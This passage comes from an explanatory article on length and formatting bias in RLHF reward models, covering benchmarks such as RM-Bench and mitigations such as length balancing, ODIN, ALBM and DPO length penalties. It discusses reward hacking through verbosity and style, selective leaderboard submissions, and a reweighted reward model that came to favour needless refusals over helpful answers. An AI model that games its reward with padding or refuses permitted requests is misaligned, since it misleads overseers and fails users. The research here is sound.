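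Choosing the best of several variants could also have raised the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 Meta variants in private tests on the arena in the month before the release. If 27 variants were equally good and a developer published only the highest score, that score would on average be too high by about two standard deviations of the measurement error. It isn't known whether Meta chose its version this way. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to the arena and so has an interest in how the arena treats competitors.

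Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer can gain by training on the arena's own data. When they raised that data's share of the training mix from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They did not determine how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from a closer match to voters' tastes in style.

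### Do answers still get longer in training?

In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues write that the bias towards verbosity persists across training methods, including DPO. But for answers that users read, they rely largely on earlier experiments such as Singhal and colleagues', and they include no new measurements from current commercial models.

Answers don't always get longer during training. They stayed about the same length in one of NVIDIA's two training runs from 2024, although they grew in the other. The French arena's corrected rankings suggest that finished models also differ widely in style. But the length of a finished model's answers doesn't show whether preference training made them longer, because models may start with answers of different lengths.

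To settle the question for a particular model, its developer would have to report the average length of answers to the same prompts before and after preference training, along with a measure of whether the added text was useful. Arena comparisons can't provide the length before training, because users see only the finished model. The 2,000 published comparisons for the experimental Llama 4 version therefore show how long its answers were, but not how much of that length came from preference training.

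## How can one tell whether a reward model scores the surface?

A developer can check a reward model for biases before training a policy on it. The basic test is to change one surface feature of an answer, keep the substance the same, and see whether the score changes. If "Boil the egg for ten minutes, then put it in cold water" scores 1.2 as a sentence and 1.5 as two bullet points, the bullets add 0.3 points. If adding bullets to an answer with the wrong boiling time also makes it outscore the correct answer, the bonus is large enough to change the ranking.

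Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in an existing dataset is no substitute, because, as with Arena votes, those answers differ in other ways too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a feature as

effect = average of [r(y₁) − r(y₀)]

where y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature. The result can depend on which answers one starts from. Lengthening short answers may raise the score a lot while shortening long ones barely lowers it, so RATE estimates the two effects separately.

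### Rewrites that change more than they should

Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model rewrite existing answers, but the rewrites rarely change only the intended feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates padding with a ten-word sentence on how exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress. The padded version, at 41 words, also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions the hormone cortisol and turns stronger muscles into "muscular fortification". If the two versions get different scores, the cause could be the length, the new content or the harder vocabulary.

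Some of these side effects show up if the model rewrites the answer again to undo the change. If only the intended feature had changed, the scores should return to their original values. They did not when Reber and colleagues tried this with positive and negative tone. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typos, whichever way it was changing the tone.

One solution is to lengthen the answer, shorten it again, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Suppose a short answer with typos scores 1.0, correcting the typos adds 0.3 and lengthening the answer adds 0.2. If the longer rewrite also corrects the typos, it scores 1.5, and comparing it with the original would give length an effect of 0.5. Shortening that rewrite gives a short answer without typos, which scores 1.3. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.2, which is the true effect of length.

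This works only if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the effect of the feature. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a model is likely to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop some when it shortens one, and those changes don't cancel. Tests of length therefore need another safeguard, such as questions with checkable answers or people's judgements of the same pairs.

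### RM-Bench: style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on answers that contain errors. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding seven words to the end of the wrong sentence about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

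RM-Bench has 1,327 questions on chat, maths, code and safety, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Earlier tests often took the good answer from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both correct and wrong. For chat, the researchers had it insert factual errors, and people checked that the errors were there. For maths and code, they sampled many answers and used known solutions or program tests to identify the correct ones. For safety, the correct response is to refuse a harmful request or to help with one that only sounds harmful.

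GPT-4o's answers were detailed and used Markdown. The researchers had it strip out the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one give nine pairings. An invented reward model might put the correct answer first this often:

| Correct answer ↓ / Wrong answer → | Concise | Detailed, plain | Detailed, formatted |
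|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70% | 45% | 35% |
| Detailed, plain | 86% | 72% | 55% |
| Detailed, formatted | 92% | 80% | 74% |

The top row shows that this model scores longer answers and Markdown higher. The correct answer stays the same and the wrong one keeps its error, but accuracy falls from 70% to 45% when the wrong answer is longer, and to 35% when it also has Markdown.

In the easy split, the three cells below the diagonal, the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one, and accuracy here averages 86%. In the normal split, the diagonal, the two answers match in style, and accuracy averages 72%. In the hard split, the three cells above the diagonal, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, and accuracy averages 45%. The overall average is 68%, but a model with no style bias would get the same average if it scored 68% in every cell.

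A simple model shows what these gaps mean. Suppose that, when styles match, the correct answer's lead in score follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that extra style adds a bonus b. Then

easy = Φ((m + b) / s), normal = Φ(m / s), hard = Φ((m − b) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Hard accuracy drops below 50% exactly when the bonus for style exceeds the average lead for being correct. The top model in Liu, Yao and colleagues' 2024 ranking, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. The easy and hard scores put b at 0.66 standard deviations and m at 0.57, so style counted for slightly more than correctness.

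A negative b reverses the pattern. SOLAR-10.7B scored 57.5% on the easy split and 69.4% on the hard one, which suggests that it favoured short, plain answers. Its score on the hard split was the highest among the 20 best models in the ranking, so a high score there is reassuring only if the score on the easy split is similar.

### Current scores on the hard split

Many public reward models still do badly. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a September paper on repairing reward models, tested five of them on RM-Bench before repair. The paper's averages range from 44.6% to 60.0%, but they weight every pair equally, and a third of the pairs come from safety, the easiest domain. The last column below weights the four domains equally, as RM-Bench's official scoring does.

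| Reward model | Chat | Code | Maths | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32% | 55% | 49% | 84% | 55% |
| InternLM2-7B | 19% | 25% | 67% | 77% | 47% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30% | 32% | 31% | 90% | 46% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 33% | 26% | 26% | 94% | 44% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 17% | 24% | 32% | 79% | 38% |

Ordinary training still produces the bias. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a new reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a widely used preference dataset. It scored 87.6% on the easy split and 42.4% on the hard one, averaged over five runs. Wang et al. describe the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on 26 million curated pairs, as the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench. The model in the table is one of the smaller ones in that series, so current models may be able to score higher than 55%.

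The very low chat scores may be due partly to the test. In chat, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones average 489. A reader might reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake to a correct one that leaves most things out. In code, the same averages are 503 and 658 tokens, and a program either works or doesn't, so a low score is harder to attribute to the test.

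Comparing plain and formatted answers doesn't isolate the effect of Markdown either. In the safety domain, the correct answers average 385 tokens with formatting and 172 without it, so GPT-4o removed far more than Markdown symbols.

Scoring correctness and verbosity on separate scales doesn't guarantee that the correctness score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reward model uses separate scales, but in maths and code its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

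Liu, Yao and colleagues also checked whether RM-Bench scores predict how well policies perform after training. For four reward models, they compared the scores with the maths, code and safety results of policies trained on those models with PPO. The correlation was 0.55, against 0.21 for RewardBench. With only four reward models, the 0.55 could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Overcorrection in arithmetic

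School arithmetic makes it easier to change length without changing what counts as a correct answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution at two to three times the length with the same answer, and these long versions averaged 477 words.

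The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The incorrect solution is the same in both columns, so an unbiased model should do equally well in each.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
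| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa had the familiar bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually ranked them correctly when the correct one was much longer. Its score in the verbose column was the highest in the group, so that column alone would make it look like the best judge of arithmetic.

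The four newer models had the opposite bias. Skywork-Qwen-8B was the most accurate when solutions were concise, but lengthening the correct ones lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points. On balance, the extra words made it score a correct solution below a wrong one for about one problem in seven.

Fein and colleagues don't require a reward model to be neutral about length. Nobody needs 477 words on a school sum, so a model can score a rambling correct solution below a crisp correct one. But it shouldn't score the rambling one below a solution with the wrong answer, because a student can skim past padding but will copy down the wrong number. The newer models penalize length heavily enough to do this, which makes the penalty an overcorrection.

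Fein and colleagues blame the training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the same model with and without the curation. A fairly small model wrote the long solutions, so they could also contain mistakes that justify a lower score. But removing a length-related direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B's internal representation raised its accuracy on verbose solutions to 81.4% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged, which is evidence against mistakes being the cause.

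The results also show that a correlation between score and length can be misleading. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised verbose solutions in the arithmetic test, but its scores had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench 2, a broad set of questions and answers. The longer answers there may have been better. A developer who saw only the correlation might have added a length penalty and made the overcorrection worse.

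### When people share the preference

Outside arithmetic, it is less obvious what an unbiased score would be, because a list, for example, may be easier to read than a paragraph. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared reward models with people on the same pairs of answers. They used RATE's double rewrites to create 100 pairs for each of several features, including length, list-like structure, jargon and vagueness. Four reward models scored the answers, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

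| Feature added | Reward models chose the altered answer | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models' choices are misleading without the last column. The models chose the more structured answer nine times out of ten, but people chose it about as often, and the models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of pairs. The models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, which is close to neutral, while people chose it only a fifth of the time.

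The models also tended to favour jargon in pairs where the human majority did not. If the models and the human majority had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the jargon pairs. They disagreed on more than half, so the models' scores did not help predict which technical answers people would accept.

Most of the questions in the vagueness pairs were research questions about language processing. The vague answer in each pair touched on many aspects of the topic without explaining any, and the other explained one in depth. In the published example, the reward model scored a list of broad headings such as data, methods and applications higher than an account of particular models and what they do. This error is worrying because the vague answer looks well organised and complete. But the vague rewrite also introduced a list, so structure may explain part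 of the preference.

Some of the bias may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four models, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with expert content, so a model can learn to reward the terms themselves. The rewritten pairs expose this. Bharadwaj and colleagues also point out that a feature is more noticeable when little else differs, which may have made people judge it more harshly.

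The human judgements have limits too. Reported agreement on the length pairs was 71.9%, but that figure counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so only about one vote in six was unanimous. Still, random voting would push the rate at which people chose the longer answer towards 50%, so it can't explain why they chose it only a third of the time. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, and they knew what the study was about.

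For jargon, the researchers requested one rewrite for technically proficient readers and one for non-experts. The judges came from an online panel and weren't selected for knowledge of the topics. Specialists might have chosen the technical version more often, so the gap partly reflects which reader the researchers had in mind.

### Real votes for the shorter answer

Arena-StyleConflict, a test set that Liu, Miao and colleagues built for *BIASREDUCER*, uses existing answers instead of rewriting them. The researchers started with about 140,000 votes on Arena and kept English conversations with one exchange, no code and a clear winner. They then selected pairs in which the voter had chosen the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. The final set has 1,000 pairs.

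A reward model that simply favours long, formatted answers will fail nearly every pair. The five models from the RM-Bench table agreed with between 20% and 51% of the votes, with InternLM2-7B highest. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, which did best on RM-Bench's hard split, agreed with only 23%. Evidently, a model can be good at rejecting a longer answer with a clear error but bad at predicting when a user will prefer the shorter of two acceptable answers.

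The Skywork result is also surprising because the models in the same series with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters penalised long solutions in the arithmetic test. If all three behave alike, the series overcorrects for length in arithmetic but still favours longer responses in conversation. A single length penalty would then make the scoring of conversation better and that of arithmetic worse.

Low scores on this set partly reflect how the researchers chose the votes. As in the early comparison of GPT-4 with human raters, voters will sometimes have been wrong to choose the shorter answer, so even a perfect judge would disagree with some of the votes, while a program that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The set would be more informative alongside a matching one in which voters chose the longer answer, because a reward model that did well on both would have to be using something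 other than length.

### Choosing a test

The tests suit different questions, and some of their blind spots are easy to overlook:

| Test | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pairs, scores only | How many points a feature earns | Whether readers share the preference |
| RM-Bench | Whether style outweighs an error, and in which direction | Whether padding raises the score of a correct answer that has no wrong rival |
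| Arithmetic solutions | Length bias and overcorrection | Biases about formatting, or about length in open-ended answers |
| Rewritten pairs judged by people | Preferences that readers don't share | Biases that models and judges have in common |
| Arena-StyleConflict | A preference for length or formatting that overrides real votes | Overcorrection |

A direct test of concision could start with an answer that explains how to undo a Git commit and includes both empty praise and a warning about lost work. Deleting the praise should raise the score, and deleting the warning should lower it. A reward model that favours length would fail the first check, and one that overcorrects for length would fail the second.

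A reward model that passes every test could still mislead a policy in training, because the policy can start producing kinds of answers that no fixed test set contains.

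## How can the training data or objective be changed to prevent it?

If a reward model favors surface features such as length, a developer can retrain it on different data or with a different loss to weaken the link between those features and reward. But raters sometimes prefer a longer answer for good reason, such as when it warns users that they could lose work, and a crude fix teaches the model to undervalue such answers.

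### Balancing the lengths

Length balancing, one of the oldest fixes, discards preference pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. Singhal and colleagues tried it with mixed results. If the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 pairs with similar differences in length, discarding 200 of those wins would leave 400 on each side, so length would no longer predict the winner. The method needs no extra computation, but in this example it removes a fifth of the data.

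A later test was less favourable. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, on the WebGPT data with and without balancing. Balancing changed the correlation between score and length from 0.51 to −0.11, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. The error rate fell from 64% to 37% on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer, but rose from 19% to 44% on pairs where they had chosen the longer one.

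The policy trained on the balanced reward model also became terse. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before training and 261 for the policy trained on the standard reward model. GPT-4o preferred the standard policy's answers in 45% of comparisons and the balanced policy's in 25%, and the rest were ties.

Bu and colleagues concluded that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old usually wants more words than someone who asks what makes garlic taste hot. This conclusion is plausible, but the doubled error rate on "length-sensitive" pairs is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The researchers called a pair length-sensitive whenever the longer answer had won, without checking whether the question needed a long answer. A reward model that always picks the longer answer gets all of those pairs right and all the others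 wrong, so almost any change that stops it from guessing by length will increase errors on the length-sensitive pairs and reduce them on the rest. The drop in overall accuracy is stronger evidence, though it could also mean that the balanced model no longer reproduces a bias in the test votes.

### Adding pairs in which the plainer answer wins

A developer can also add training pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that reward models favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did. They searched the models' training data for pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. In the new pair, the original preferred answer is still marked as preferred.

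For example, suppose "Boil the egg for ten minutes" was preferred to "Boil the egg for a while". The new pair keeps the preferred answer but replaces the rejected one with "Subject the egg to ebullition for an indeterminate interval". A reward model that favours technical words may get this pair wrong, and training then lowers the score it gives those words. The researchers added ordinary pairs from Arena so that the new data would not differ too much from the old, and fine-tuned the reward models on the mixture.

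The models' rate of disagreement with the human majority then fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Their RewardBench scores barely changed.

But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list-like structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the models' preference for structure had already matched people's.

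The recipe makes overcorrection likely, because the feature always appears in the losing answer of a new pair. A reward model can learn from this to penalise lists when it should only stop rewarding them for their own sake. Adding the feature to the winning answer in equally many pairs would stop it from helping to predict the winner. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, also generates extra pairs, designed to separate content quality from verbosity. The main drawback of such methods is the rewriting, which the developer has to repeat for every feature. A rewrite that adds facts along with words will also teach the reward model the wrong lesson about length.

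### Reweighting the pairs by their effect on a test

Both repairs described so far require the developer to name the feature to remove. Patterning starts from test results instead. It keeps the preference data but changes how much each pair counts in training. Wang and colleagues tested it on a 9-billion-parameter reward model in *Patterning in Practice*.

To find the weights, the researchers first trained a reward model in the usual way. They then sampled many slightly different versions of its parameters and recorded each version's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard splits. If versions that do better on a certain pair also tend to do better on the hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The measure of this effect is

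susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative value means that extra weight on the pair should lower the loss on the split.

The researchers next chose a target: a higher loss on the easy split, where style helps, and a lower loss on the other two. Each pair's weight is

weight = 1 + α × s

where s is the pair's share of the smallest overall adjustment that should produce the target, and α sets the strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the winner and loser and used the weight without its minus sign. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data.

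| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, one target for all domains | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, separate targets by domain | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

In the simple model of RM-Bench scores introduced earlier, using a single target reduces the bonus for style from 0.67 to 0.23 standard deviations and the average lead for being correct from 0.48 to 0.40. Hard accuracy therefore rises because style counts for less, not because the reward model has become better at spotting errors. Hard accuracy rose from 30% to 66% in chat but stayed at 29% in code.

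As a side effect, the single target made the model often score a needless refusal above a helpful answer. On the easy split of RM-Bench's safety questions that only sound harmful, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. The researchers traced much of the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 without reducing the overall gain on the hard split.

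Setting separate targets for each domain avoided most of this damage but gave a smaller gain on the hard split and a larger loss on RewardBench 2. Weighting pairs by length alone did much worse. It raised accuracy on the hard split above accuracy on the easy split, a sign of overcorrection, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score far more.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on NVIDIA B200 processors, and each new target requires retraining. The same weights raised hard accuracy by 16 points on a smaller model of the same family and 14 points on a larger one, but by only 3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the gains. They had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings.

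### Stating the length in the prompt

Reweighting can't help if the prompt doesn't indicate how long the answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff. A few sentences might suit someone reading on a phone, while another reader might want several pages. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained models to obey an explicit word limit.

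Their method makes two new records from each pair in an existing dataset. Suppose the chosen answer has 120 words and the rejected one has 50. One record adds a limit of 130 words to the prompt, which both answers meet, so the winner stays the same. The other adds a random limit between 50 and 120 words, say 80, which the longer answer breaks, so the shorter one wins. If the chosen answer is the shorter one, it wins in both records. The researchers skipped pairs whose lengths differed by fewer than ten words, which left 2,977 of 3,200 pairs, and made 5,954 new records from them. They then trained with DPO on the original pairs and the new records together, so that the model could also handle prompts without a limit.

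For each of 802 prompts, the researchers set a length limit equal to the shortest answer from three strong models. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37% and Llama 3 70B 10%. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of training methods, models trained on the new pairs broke the limits much less often and won more comparisons, without getting worse at standard tasks. Answers over the limit automatically lost these comparisons, so the win rate partly measures how often models kept to the limit.

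One of the published examples shows that a response can obey a length limit without giving the help requested. A user asks for help with handwriting. Under a 20-word limit, the trained model says in 12 words that it would be happy to help, but offers no advice. With a limit of 40 words, it gives some useful tips in 31. With no limit, it writes 456 words.

The method therefore lets whoever writes the prompt control the answer's length, but it doesn't teach the model which words are needless or make answers concise when the prompt sets no limit. In the reversed pairs, the model learns to prefer an answer that raters had judged worse, which makes sense only if the limit is a firm requirement. The method suits a company that knows its answers will appear on a small screen and can add the limit to every prompt, but people asking simple questions are unlikely to set one themselves.

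### A length term in the DPO loss

Other methods leave the pairs alone and change what the model learns from them. To limit DPO's drift towards long answers, Park and colleagues subtracted α points of reward for each token from the objective. Working backwards from this objective, as in ordinary DPO, gives the loss

−log σ(g₁ − g₂ + α × (L₁ − L₂))

Here g₁ and g₂ are the implicit rewards, β log(p/q), of the chosen and rejected answers, and L₁ and L₂ are their lengths in tokens.

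The length term has a plus sign because it accounts for part of the longer answer's win in advance, which leaves less for the policy to learn from that pair. This gives a longer chosen answer a lower loss, but the policy can't reduce its loss by lengthening answers, because the answers in the data are fixed.

Suppose α is 0.01, the value used for one set of dialogue runs. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both implicit rewards are zero. The last column shows how strongly each pair pushes the policy towards the chosen answer, measured as one minus the predicted chance that this answer wins.

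| Pair | Predicted chance | Loss | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, ordinary DPO | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Chosen answer is 50 tokens longer | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter | 38% | 0.97 | 0.62 |

With the length term, a win by the shorter answer initially counts about 1.6 times as much as a win by the longer one.

Developers need to choose α carefully, because the penalty changes the growth in length from the earlier formula to (a − α) × s² / β. In the earlier example, where a was 0.002, setting α to the same value would cancel the growth of 128 tokens, but setting it to 0.003 would shorten the average answer from 200 tokens to 136. Nobody knows a in advance, so developers have to find a suitable α by trial and error. Apart from this tuning, the method adds almost no work.

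In Park and colleagues' experiments, the length term kept answers much closer to their original length. At the same β, it made no significant difference to the win rate. But among models that wrote answers of similar length, those trained with the length term had win rates nearly 20% better on dialogue and nearly 15% better on summaries. Ordinary DPO needed a high β to keep answers short, which also held back other improvements, whereas models with the length term could use a low β. GPT-4 was the judge, but its preference for long answers can't explain an advantage between answers of similar length.

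A fixed penalty per token assumes that raters value the tenth extra sentence as much as the first. In the French arena votes, length mattered more among short answers, which suggests that they don't. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming such a straight-line relationship or not describing the bias at all, and fit its shape instead. SamPO avoids choosing a penalty. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it samples tokens so that the preferred and rejected answers contribute more equally to the DPO comparison.

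### A separate model for length

A reward model can also learn less from length if another model has already accounted for it. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a main reward model with 7 billion parameters alongside a small one with 560 million. During training, they combined the two outputs for each answer:

combined output ∝ main model's output × small model's output

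Suppose the main model rates two answers equally, at 0.5 each, while the small one gives 0.8 to the longer answer and 0.2 to the shorter. The combined outputs are also 0.8 and 0.2. If the longer answer won, the prediction is fairly good, and the main model has little to learn from the pair. If the shorter answer won, the error is large, and the main model has to learn to score that answer higher based on its content. The researchers discard the small model before PPO, so only the main model's scores train the policy.

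No term in the loss specifically trains the small model to learn length. The researchers relied on the model's limited capacity and a higher learning rate, which tend to favour simple patterns. They also added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the words. The small model may therefore learn other simple patterns, including useful ones, and the main model would then neglect those too.

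In a plot of 4,000 answers, the main model's scores were spread much more evenly across lengths than a standard reward model's. But the paper's example of an improved answer is ungrammatical. A user asks for a sentence containing the saying "a stitch in time saves nine". The policy trained on the standard reward model uses it correctly in a short remark about car repairs. The new policy's answer is shorter, but it says that fixing a leak "is a stitch in time saves nine".

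### ODIN's two scores

*ODIN* (2024) replaces the small model with a second output on the same reward model. One output is meant to score quality and the other length. Suppose the plain egg answer gets 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for length, while the elaborate one gets 0.9 and 0.8. The elaborate answer has the higher total, 1.7 against 1.2, which correctly predicts that raters will choose it. But the developer trains the policy on only the quality score, which is higher for the plain answer.

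To separate the two scores, ODIN minimises

ranking loss + |corr(Q, L)| − corr(S, L) + |w₁ · w₂|

where Q is the quality score, S is the length score and L is the number of tokens. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to Q + S. The correlation terms push Q towards zero correlation with length and S towards perfect correlation. The last term pushes the two outputs to use different directions in the model's internal representation, with w₁ and w₂ as their weights. Setting w₁ to zero would satisfy the added terms without measuring quality at all, so the method fixes the size of both sets of weights.

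On a test set where people had chosen the longer answer 66% of the time, ODIN cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when people had chosen the shorter answer, ODIN's quality score matched their choice only 45% of the time, up from 39% with a standard reward model. A correlation near zero across a dataset therefore doesn't mean that a reward model will reliably score the shorter answer higher when people prefer it.

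The researchers then trained many policies, and GPT-4 compared their answers at similar lengths. Policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with a per-token penalty during reinforcement learning. Eight college students compared answers too, using instructions that listed clarity, directness and brevity among the criteria. They preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths tested, by a wider margin for longer answers. The second output adds almost no computation, and ODIN needs no extra tuning during reinforcement learning.

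ODIN did worse in Bu and colleagues' experiment. The reward model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 57.9%, and its error rate on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer rose to 45%, much as it had with balancing. The resulting policy did better than the reward model, winning 28% of comparisons with the standard policy and losing 31%, although its answers were about a fifth shorter.

Forcing the correlation to zero is hard to justify if longer answers are better on average. If the short answers in a dataset often omit something necessary, an accurate quality score will correlate with length, and ODIN will distort it. Zhao and colleagues express a similar doubt about their own work, since people often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them.

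### Letting the question decide how much length counts

Bu and colleagues propose keeping ODIN's two scores but not discarding the one for length. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), adds a third output that reads only the question and decides how much length should matter:

reward = quality score + w(question) × length score

Suppose a brief answer has a quality score of 1.2 and a length score of 0.5, while a detailed one has 1.0 and 1.5. The total is the quality score plus the length score multiplied by a weight, w. If w is 0.1, the totals are 1.25 and 1.15, so the brief answer scores higher. If w is 0.8, they are 1.6 and 2.2, so the detailed answer scores higher. The model learns w from the same preference data. Scoring an answer takes 0.75% longer.

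The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people's choices. The first three rows are for Vicuna 7B trained on WebGPT, and the second and third show its results on other datasets. The last two rows are for reward models that start from different models.

| Test | Standard | Balanced | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
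| Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

ALBM beat balancing and ODIN in every row, which supports the claim that applying one rule to all questions discards useful information. But it beat the standard reward model in only two of the five rows, and most of those differences are small enough that retraining could change the order. On WebGPT, its error rate was 47% when people chose the shorter answer and 30% when they chose the longer one. Both figures lie between those of the standard model and those of balancing and ODIN, so ALBM is partly a compromise.

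The policy results are more encouraging. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy in 37% of comparisons and the standard policy in 28%, even though ALBM's answers were shorter (228 tokens versus 261).

ALBM therefore avoids treating all questions alike, but it doesn't resolve the harder question of whether raters were right to prefer the longer answer. If raters choose long replies to legal questions because they look careful, the third output will learn to reward length there. Even where detail is welcome, the length score can't distinguish a necessary warning from a paragraph of padding, so a policy can still increase its reward by adding either. A fairer test would sort pairs by whether people had marked the extra text as useful, rather than by which answer had won.

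## How can a finished reward model be corrected?

All the repairs in the previous section involve training on different data or with a different loss. A developer who has downloaded someone else's reward model may lack the data or computing power for that, but can still correct its scores. The simplest methods adjust a score after the model produces it. Others change the numbers inside the model that it uses to calculate the score.

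### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The simplest correction charges every answer for its length:

corrected score = r − α × L

Here r is the original score, L is the number of tokens and α is the penalty per token. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the question about undoing a Git commit. The last three columns show the corrected scores for different values of α.

| Answer | Tokens | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 |
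|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, with no warning | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | **0.8** |
| Short, with the advice the user needs | 50 | 1.6 | **1.1** | 0.6 |
| Padded | 110 | **1.9** | 0.8 | −0.3 |

The short answer wins only if α is between 0.005 and 0.015. The padded answer wins below that range, and the terse command, which can destroy the user's work, wins above it.

A value of α that suits one prompt can be wrong for another. Suppose a second user asks how to combine two conflicting versions of a file. A complete answer of 400 tokens scores 2.5, and a 150-token answer that leaves out a step scores 1.5. The complete answer wins only if α is below 0.004, but the first question needs an α above 0.005, so no single value works for both.

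The right length penalty also depends on the reward model, because reward models score on different scales. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) followed earlier work in subtracting one point per thousand characters. Fein and colleagues report that preferred answers on RewardBench 2 outscored rejected ones by an average of 10.7 points with Skywork-Qwen-8B but only 2.8 with AllenAI-Llama-8B. The same penalty would therefore affect AllenAI-Llama-8B's rankings much more.

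### Fitting a curve to the scores

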